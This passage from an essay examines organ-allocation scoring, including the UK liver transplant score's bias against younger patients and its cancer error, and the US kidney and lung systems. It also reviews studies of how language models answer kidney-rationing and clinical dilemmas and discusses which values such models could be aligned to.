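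The developers stopped at five years because they had little data on longer survival. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group warned the developers in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group said that the limit would underestimate what younger patients gain. It also pointed out that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else, while children had priority for some livers. The developers kept the limit in 2018 and again when they updated the score in 2022.

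A longer horizon would help younger patients, though perhaps less than my invented figures suggest.

*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (2026) compared patients who did and did not receive a liver, over a longer period. On average, patients aged 18 to 29 gained 4.9 years, those aged 30 to 49 gained 6.4, those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.3, and those aged 70 or over gained 3.7. The period still cuts off some of what the youngest would gain, but these figures do not support a rule that the younger patient always benefits more.

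Narayanan and colleagues also notice that the score hardly measures benefit. Because predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for every patient, subtracting predicted survival without one mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die. The working group had chosen benefit over need, but the resulting score is close to a sickest-first rule that counts age as a sign of sickness.

This weakens another of their claims, that predictive scores build in a utilitarian view of ethics. A utilitarian who cared about years of life would object to this score as strongly as the younger patients do. But their claim that scores favour whatever is easy to calculate is right. No committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, so the formula leaves out drinking, along with the complaint that many younger patients were born with their disease.

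### Fewer deaths, but a harder wait for the young

Allen and colleagues report that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplants did not get worse.

The later record is less clear. Among adults who joined the list between March 2014 and March 2017, before the scheme began, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Among those who joined after it began, NHS Blood and Transplant puts the share between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. The pandemic also disrupted transplants during this period. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the early gains came from measuring need better, or from the move to a national list, which helped very ill patients in areas that had been short of livers.

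The scheme's defenders have a good argument about age. Attia and colleagues report that death rates on the list became equal across age groups after the change. An older patient could say that fairness requires this, because everyone waiting should have the same chance of surviving the wait. A younger patient could reply that she has more to lose. They disagree about whether to prioritise saving lives or saving years of life, and the working group's two aims did not resolve that question. The five-year limit resolved it in the older patient's favour, apparently unintentionally.

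Patients also had trouble finding out how the score applied to them. Narayanan and colleagues draw on a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and she could not appeal. She finally saw how much age mattered when she tried a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built.

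Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Attia and colleagues found, however, that some younger patients did reach the necessary score, but only when much sicker. By Daniels and Sabin's standards, the scheme only partly met the publicity condition and had no appeals process for patients like Meredith.

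### The cancer error

The first version of the score also strangely predicted that, without a transplant, a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient who didn't have cancer. This lowered cancer patients' scores, and for about three years the scheme rarely offered them livers through the score. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) criticised such results in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*.

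The developers had used separate models for patients with and without cancer, based on different sets of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or otherwise healthier, so they could have lived longer on average even though cancer helped none of them. Nobody could see the problem by reading the numbers in either model alone. It appeared only when someone ran the same imaginary patient through both.

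Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the defence was that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, that they often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The risk of recurrence is a good reason to predict shorter survival after a transplant, but not to predict that cancer will lengthen a patient's life before one.

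Prasad also wrote that "transplantation remains a zero-sum game", so any change in the ranking helps one patient by harming another. That is true while livers are scarce, but it was also true of the 2018 change, which harmed younger patients.

The developers updated the score in October 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients. In a smaller change in May 2023, they set the effect of being in hospital to zero after a discussion among the scheme's monitors and advisers, even though it had helped to predict how long patients without cancer would survive. A statistical link does not oblige anyone to use a factor, so the developers could have reduced the effect of age in the same way.

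### What the 2025 review recommended

A committee led by the liver specialist Doug Thorburn reviewed the scheme in 2025. That April, several patient charities asked the committee to have the calculation peer reviewed and to publish it in a form patients could understand. Their statement appears in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties.

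In September the charity responded to a draft of the review. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), the draft recommended:

- a score based on need, which would include quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD does
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an immediate way for patients to appeal against their priority
- a tool with which patients and others could calculate scores
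- one system for all patients, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses

The first recommendation would abandon the aim the score is named for. It would probably help younger patients, because the two age groups in Attia and colleagues' study had the same median UKELD score. But if older patients die sooner at the same level of severity, more of them would die waiting. The draft also acknowledged that the risk of death does not fully capture need. Some patients with bile-duct disease describe years on the list as "just existing", which a prediction of survival does not measure. The committee found no well-tested way to measure quality of life for this purpose, and whoever builds the new score will have to decide how many points to give a year of misery compared with a higher risk of death. They will have to make similar decisions about the extra points for particular diagnoses.

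Manas (2025), the medical director for transplantation at NHS Blood and Transplant, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete. Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of both critical papers, would lead the work of implementing it. The announcement gave no date for a new score. PSC Support had already complained that some changes agreed years earlier had never taken effect. It also wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors could use them to help patients whom the score disadvantaged.

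### Kidneys and lungs in the United States

American officials considered a benefit score for kidneys a decade before the British liver scheme began. The proposal, called Life Years from Transplant, would have based priority largely on how much longer a patient could expect to live with a new kidney than on dialysis. The score counted the gain over a whole lifetime, so it would have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones, the opposite of what happened with British livers.

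David Robinson tells the story in *Voices in the Code*, which Narayanan and colleagues recommend as an account of public participation. The transplant network presented its idea at public meetings and dropped it after patients and others objected, partly on behalf of older people. The system introduced instead in 2014 uses predicted survival mainly for the best fifth of kidneys, which go first to the fifth of patients likely to live longest. Waiting time matters more for the other kidneys, and it counts from the start of dialysis even if the patient joined the list later, which removes some of the advantage of registering early.

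The process took about ten years, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that a far worse system stayed in place during that time. Consultation also does not guarantee a better result. British patients identified the main flaw in the liver score in 2015, but nobody had to change the score or explain why it wasn't changed.

For lungs, the American network chose to put its values into one sum. Its older system had sorted patients into groups, so that a small difference in distance could outweigh a large difference in urgency. In the system that began in March 2023, called continuous distribution, a patient receives a rating between 0 and 1 on each goal, and the score is the weighted total:

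Score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the patient's rating on the first goal and w₁ is the number of points available for it. The initial weights added up to 100.

| Goal | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgency, from predicted survival without a transplant | 25 |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Help for patients who are hard to match | 15 |
| Priority for patients under 18 | 20 |
| Priority for past living donors | 5 |
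| Less travel and easier delivery | 10 |

Suppose one patient has a rating of 0.8 for urgency and 0.4 for survival after a transplant, while another has 0.3 and 0.8. If they are alike in other ways, the first gets 30 points and the second 27.5. If the second once donated a kidney, she gets five more points and moves ahead. Anyone can see from the table that a past donation is worth a fifth of the full urgency scale, and can argue that this is too much or too little. By contrast, the British score ended up giving no weight to a young patient's later years, although nobody had stated how much they should count.

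The network asked patients, doctors and others to help choose the weights by comparing goals in pairs. If someone says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after a transplant and four times as much as travel, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. People state their weights directly in this method, whereas the weights for the kidney-exchange software were inferred from survey respondents' choices between patients. Many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed could not state such weights. A ratio between goals also means little unless people know the range each scale covers. Urgency might deserve twice the weight of travel if the urgency scale runs from a year's expected survival to a week's, but not if it runs from a year's to eleven months'.

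The political scientist David Weimer found that the weights were later used as settings in an optimisation. Researchers simulated how different weights would affect deaths, travel and access for various groups, and a committee could then look for weights that produced the results it wanted. This is a sensible way to avoid surprises like the one in Britain, but a weight chosen this way no longer measures how much people think a goal matters. If children already did well under a particular set of weights, for example, the committee could lower the points for being under 18 without thinking children any less important. The value judgement would then lie in the choice between predicted results, so the public would need to see and debate those results.

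### When the score predicts the wrong thing

A predictive system's target variable is the quantity it is built to estimate. Official descriptions of the liver score list its inputs, but Narayanan and colleagues argue that the target often matters more for fairness. Readers could see that age was an input, but to know that it would count against the young, they also had to know that the target was survival over five years.

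The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from American care-management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complicated illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined software that selected patients by predicting what their care would cost. Cost was a stand-in for need because sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care and cost less than equally sick white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, even though the software did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

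Predicting illness instead of cost would fix much of that problem, because the programme's purpose was to help the people who needed care most. The liver score is harder to fix. With perfect data on how long every patient would live, its designers could count survival over a whole life instead of five years, which would move the 30-year-old in the example ahead of the 65-year-old. They would still have to decide whether that was an improvement, since the 65-year-old would probably die first.

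## What do language models do with rationing choices, and what should they be aligned to?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text from patterns they learned in training. Unlike the American lung score, whose points for urgency anyone can look up, they have no list of points, and nobody can directly see how much they favour youth or a long wait. Researchers therefore study them much as they study people, by describing patients and asking who should be treated. The answers matter because doctors and patients already ask these systems for advice.

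### Almost the same answer every time

*Who Gets the Kidney?* describes tests of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 14 questions, 60 times each, about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. People had already answered the same questions for McElfresh's study of indecision. About 17% of their answers went against the majority, while the models departed from their own most common answer only 0.2% to 6% of the time.

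The 17% measures disagreement between people, whereas the other percentages measure how much one model varies. A single person also varies less than a group, though people changed their own answers 10% to 18% of the time in contested cases. The models' consistency matters mainly because one model could advise on thousands of patients who would otherwise have had many different doctors.

A model's priorities also depend on how the test is set up. In a comparison of the eight types of patient from the kidney-exchange surveys, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put light drinking ahead of youth when they could see their earlier answers, but reversed that order when each question came in a fresh conversation. So a model can be very consistent within one setup and still reverse its priorities for a reason unrelated to the patients.

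All the models agreed with people about the two types of patient who should come first and the two who should come last. The models differed in how they combined features. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Most people also favoured the young, but heavy drinking and cancer together could outweigh youth. A strict order of features, like Sweden's ranked principles, avoids having to weight them but lets a small difference on the first feature outweigh everything else.

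The models also agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect. In contested cases, they often favoured the patient whom most people turned down. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they could work, and less to waiting time and obesity. People had disagreed with each other about those cases too, so the difference does not show that the models were wrong.

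When people could choose a coin toss, they did so in about 30% of their answers. The models rarely chose it, or the options the researchers tried in its place, "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information".

The team then fine-tuned four small models by training them further on 3,960 answers from 132 people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of new answers correctly to 77% when people had to pick a patient, and from 45% to 66% when they could toss a coin. A decision tree, a much simpler kind of program, did about as well, with 78% and 64%.

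After fine-tuning, the models often chose the coin toss, but they had learned little about which cases make people hesitate. They missed more than 75% of the tosses people made, and more than 60% of the tosses they chose were in cases where the person had picked a patient. These figures overstate the models' failure, because the prompts did not identify the person whose answer the model had to predict, and some people toss coins far more than others. If people tossed 30% of the time and nothing in the case revealed when, a model that tossed equally often would miss 70% of their tosses.

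### Blame and the random draw

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* that newer models were quite willing to leave a choice to chance when asked about blame. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model works through the problem before answering, for a total of 19 versions. In the main experiment, two patients needed a kidney and only one was available. One patient had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs, but had since stopped. The doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant, so the experiment isolated the question of personal responsibility from prognosis.

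About 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, 3% gave it to the other patient, and the rest chose a random draw. The models chose a random draw 83% of the time. They also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

The models thought the patient was at least partly to blame. In a related set of cases, they rated patients' responsibility for their own habits at 4.43 out of five, and people rated it at 4.42. This comparison slightly exaggerates the agreement because it comes from different questions. In the main experiment, the models held patients less responsible for their kidney failure than people did (3.9 out of seven against 5.2). Much of that difference came from patients who had no easy way to learn about the risk, whom the models largely excused and people did not. But the models' choices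 did not match their judgements of responsibility even when the patient had known the risk. Their rating rose to 5.1, yet they still gave the kidney to the other patient only 24% of the time.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers ask. Random draws fell from 83% to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation. Llama 4 Scout was among the exceptions, nearly always choosing the patient without the habit.

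Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasoning that five of the models wrote. In 279 answers, a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose a random draw. In 97% of these, it acknowledged the responsibility and then gave fairness as a reason to set it aside. Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer, and two of the five models supplied only an explanation written for the reader. Even so, the models' disagreement with the majority is not a mistake in reasoning, because someone can consistently think that a smoker caused his own illness and that this should not decide whether he lives. Many critics of luck egalitarianism hold this view.

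It is unclear why these models used the random draw when earlier ones avoided the coin toss. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the earlier patients differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age, while the patients in their own study differed only in blame. That is a plausible explanation, but Llama 3.3 was the only model in both studies, so changes in how companies train their models may also have contributed.

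### Fifty dilemmas and 25 doctors

Language models can also be compared with doctors, as Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 American doctors and 12 models. Some cases were about scarce organs, but others were about matters such as psychiatric detention or end-of-life care. Each offered two medically reasonable options. The doctors answered each case once, and the models answered it ten times.

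In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the doctors' votes. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and their answers varied no more in the cases that divided the doctors than in the others.

The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. On average, an answer included 86% of the values on the two sides of a case before its recommendation. A doctor who reads such an answer learns that both options have arguments for them, but not that half of her colleagues might have chosen the other option.

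Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to four values, which were patient autonomy, benefit to patients, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight of the models were within the range of the individual doctors. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group.

These weights are less certain than the choices. They depend on labels for which values each option promotes, and when other doctors relabelled the cases, the most important value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The comparison between models and doctors changed less, with mostly the same models closest to the doctors and furthest from them. But the 25 doctors in that comparison were volunteers recruited mainly through academic hospitals, and other doctors might have different priorities.

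### Rare diseases and pirate treasure

The same difficulty with labels affects a larger study of rare diseases, for which treating one patient can cost millions of dollars. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 invented cases and told them to answer with a single letter. When one of the two options represented justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time. The team classed most of these choices as equality, one kind of justice, and concluded that models put equal distribution ahead of patients' benefit.

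The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The team defined equality in terms of whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of the budget. Someone who wanted to maximise QALYs would often refuse such a therapy too, because the money could do more good elsewhere. The results therefore do not show whether the models favoured equal shares or value for money, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

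Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' choices changed with the decision-maker. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy were nearly six times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. Differences between the cases may explain this, since committees usually decide about budgets and individuals about their own care. The team suggests the models were deferring to authority, but it did not test the same case with different decision-makers. For justice, there were too few answers about individuals to make a useful comparison, with only six against 324 about committees.

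In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (September 2026) did change the question while keeping the case the same, though their subject was pirate treasure. They told each model that it was one of four pirates and had received certain items, such as a trophy and a jacket. They asked either whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. The seven main models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time.

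Most of the models had stricter standards than people. They usually accepted a division that was envy-free, meaning they would not rather have another pirate's share. But they often rejected divisions that met only weaker standards, which people accepted about half the time. A strict standard is little help with organs, because if two patients need the same kidney, one will envy the other unless the hospital throws the kidney away, as Broome noted.

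The question also influenced which standard the models used. When asked whether a share was acceptable, three models whose reasoning the researchers could read often checked whether it was a quarter of the total value or whether another pirate had done better. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain. The wording of a question could likewise give a hospital a fairness standard that nobody had chosen.

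Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. One model improved mainly by copying the most common human answer, and another became much less accurate on the questions about swapping.

### What forced choices cannot show

None of these experiments observed a hospital using a language model to ration care. A real transplant candidate has a blood type, test results and a history of other illnesses, and a doctor can ask a follow-up question or ignore the model's advice. The hospital may also give the model its own instructions. We therefore cannot infer from the percentages how many patients would gain or lose if a hospital used one of these models.

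A model could also affect rationing without comparing two patients. Suppose a doctor asks it to summarise a medical record for a committee, and the model leaves out that the patient cares for a disabled son. The committee might then choose someone else, and no forced-choice experiment would detect this influence.

Chandak and colleagues tested whether models seem decisive only because researchers instruct them to choose. When they removed that instruction, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the options. But the prompt still listed only two options, which did little to encourage a third, such as a trial of treatment or a second opinion.

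The experiments show how models tend to answer when nobody has told them which values to use. Anyone who dislikes those defaults has to say what should replace them.

### Four targets for one kidney

AI alignment means making AI systems act on values that someone must choose. A contested case from Boerstler's study can be used to compare the possible targets. Patient A would gain ten years of life from a kidney. She has waited five years and supports an elderly relative. Patient B would gain 20 years, has waited three and has no dependants. People chose A 53% of the time. Suppose a transplant service asks a model which of them should get the kidney.

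| Target | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| The majority's choice | Recommend A every time |
| The spread of human opinion | Recommend A 53% of the time and B 47% |
| A stated principle | Recommend B if the principle is to gain the most years, or A if it is to reward the longest wait |
| A decision by an accountable body | Set out the case for each patient and recommend neither |

### The majority's choice

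If the majority's choice is copied, every patient like B would lose, although nearly half of the answers favoured B and the majority's narrow lead might disappear if the same people answered again next week. A defender could reply that a service ought to treat similar patients alike, and that elections also give everything to a narrow winner. But voters know they are choosing a government and can replace it later. Survey respondents were choosing between two imaginary patients and did not know their answers might become a rule.

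Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the more basic idea that people's preferences adequately represent their values. They argue that people form preferences from their reasons and values, so a record of preferences alone leaves out much of what matters. Putting everything on one scale also hides the possibility that some values are incommensurable. The standard theory of rational choice does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

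Tan and colleagues also distinguish what a person wants overall from what they think a particular standard requires. For example, a man may want his sister to get the next kidney, but think that a transplant service should ignore what patients' brothers want. A system that added up preferences would count his wish in her favor. Tan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

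Someone who wants to keep using preferences could ask people what the service should do rather than what they want. That solves the problem of the sister but not the problem of prejudice, since people can sincerely believe that a service should put disabled patients last. Negotiation may not settle the choice either, because patients like A and patients like B might agree that the service should ignore wealth and use good medical evidence, and still disagree about who should get this kidney.

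### The spread of human opinion

A model that matched the spread of opinion would at least give B a chance, much as in the moral parliament where an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. The model's main defect is that the chances would depend on how many people hold a view rather than how good the view is. If 20% of people would turn a patient down because of her race, the model would apply their prejudice in 20% of cases. Broome holds that a fair lottery gives patients chances in proportion to their claims, and a survey does not measure those claims.

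It would also be easy to manipulate. A doctor who prefers B could ask up to three times and have an 85% chance of getting at least one recommendation for B.

The best reply is that the model should report the spread instead of acting on it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends showing several plausible choices with their frequencies. For A and B, the model's output would show that people are almost evenly divided. That is useful and hard to manipulate, but the service would still have to choose a patient.

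### A stated principle

Some philosophers who write about AI think it is a mistake to look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if somebody found that theory, evidence and argument would not convince all reasonable people, so building it into a powerful system would impose one group's values on everyone else. These philosophers propose looking for principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. For example, a religious person might support human rights because life is sacred, and a utilitarian because those rights prevent suffering. Another approach is to ask which principles people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their social position or their own moral beliefs.

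This is a good argument against letting a company build its favourite theory into a medical chatbot. But principles broad enough for everyone to accept seldom settle a case like this one. Nearly everyone could agree that bribes should not count and that patients deserve a fair chance of treatment. Supporters of A would say a fair chance means respecting the queue, while supporters of B would say it means giving more weight to the larger benefit. A veil of ignorance does not settle this either, because the result depends on how cautious the people behind it are.

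A defender could reply that broad principles only have to limit the options, and that each service can then write a more exact rule. For example, the rule might give a kidney to whoever would gain the most years, and use waiting time to decide when the difference is less than two years. Under that rule B gets the kidney, and A can see why and argue for a different rule. But once a rule is that exact, a few lines of code can apply it more reliably than a language model. The model would be more useful for explaining the rule to patients, or for noticing a case the service had not foreseen.

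### A decision by an accountable body

The last target is to have the model lay out the options for the people accountable for the decision. It would report that B would gain ten more years than A, that A has waited two years longer and supports a relative, and that the service has no policy on which of these matters more. A committee would then decide and publish its reasons.

The main defect is that the committee may not really decide. Busy members may follow whichever side the summary makes sound stronger. The models in Chandak's study mentioned most of the values on both sides, but the team suspects that the models gave more space to the ones supporting their own choice. The committee may also have no time to meet, because a donor kidney does not keep for long. If the committee does nothing and the kidney goes by default to whoever has waited longest, A gets it without anyone having defended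 that rule.

Both problems have partial solutions. The committee can set its policy in advance and meet only when a case exposes a gap in it. The service can tell the model not to recommend anyone, and check whether its summaries change when the patients appear in the opposite order. It can also record how often the committee departs from what a summary seems to favour. None of this guarantees good decisions. But if nobody can derive the right weights, there is a strong case for having people choose them openly, under conditions like Daniels and Sabin's. Of the four targets, this is the only one that requires such a choice. The committee could still use surveys and broad principles as evidence.

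### One weighting everywhere

Chandak and colleagues worry about what they call a deployment monoculture, in which one model's priorities affect patients everywhere. Suppose 1,000 pairs like A and B come up in a year. If different doctors decided and split as the survey did, about 470 patients like B would get a kidney, but none would if every hospital followed a model that always favoured A. Patients who disagree with a doctor can sometimes see another, but this wouldn't change the decision if the second hospital followed the same model.

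Uniformity can be useful, however. It would have prevented the differences between Norway's hospitals, and the American lung score deliberately applies the same weights everywhere. But those weights are public, whereas a hospital that relies on a chatbot's defaults may not know which weights it is applying, and a new version of the model could change them without anyone deciding to. Mistakes would also spread further, as the cancer error in the British liver score did even though researchers could examine the formula.

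Using several models might help in some cases. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between how much priorities varied among the 12 models and among the 25 doctors, but the samples were too small to show that the two groups were equally diverse. In the rare-disease cases, though, the choice of model made hardly any difference. When patients differed only in blame, most of the models in Hosseini's study chose a random draw, so a panel of them would usually agree with one another on such cases and disagree with most people.

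When the models do disagree, a panel would be useful as a warning. If three of five models recommend patient A and two recommend patient B, the committee knows that the case depends on values its policy may not have settled. Letting the panel vote would be much riskier, because somebody has to choose the models, and replacing one could change who gets the kidney.

Tan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems with standards suited to their different uses than one system aligned with humanity as a whole. Regions with different rationing policies could then each have a system that follows their own policy. Each region could test a model on its own contested cases before using it, and again whenever a new version comes out.
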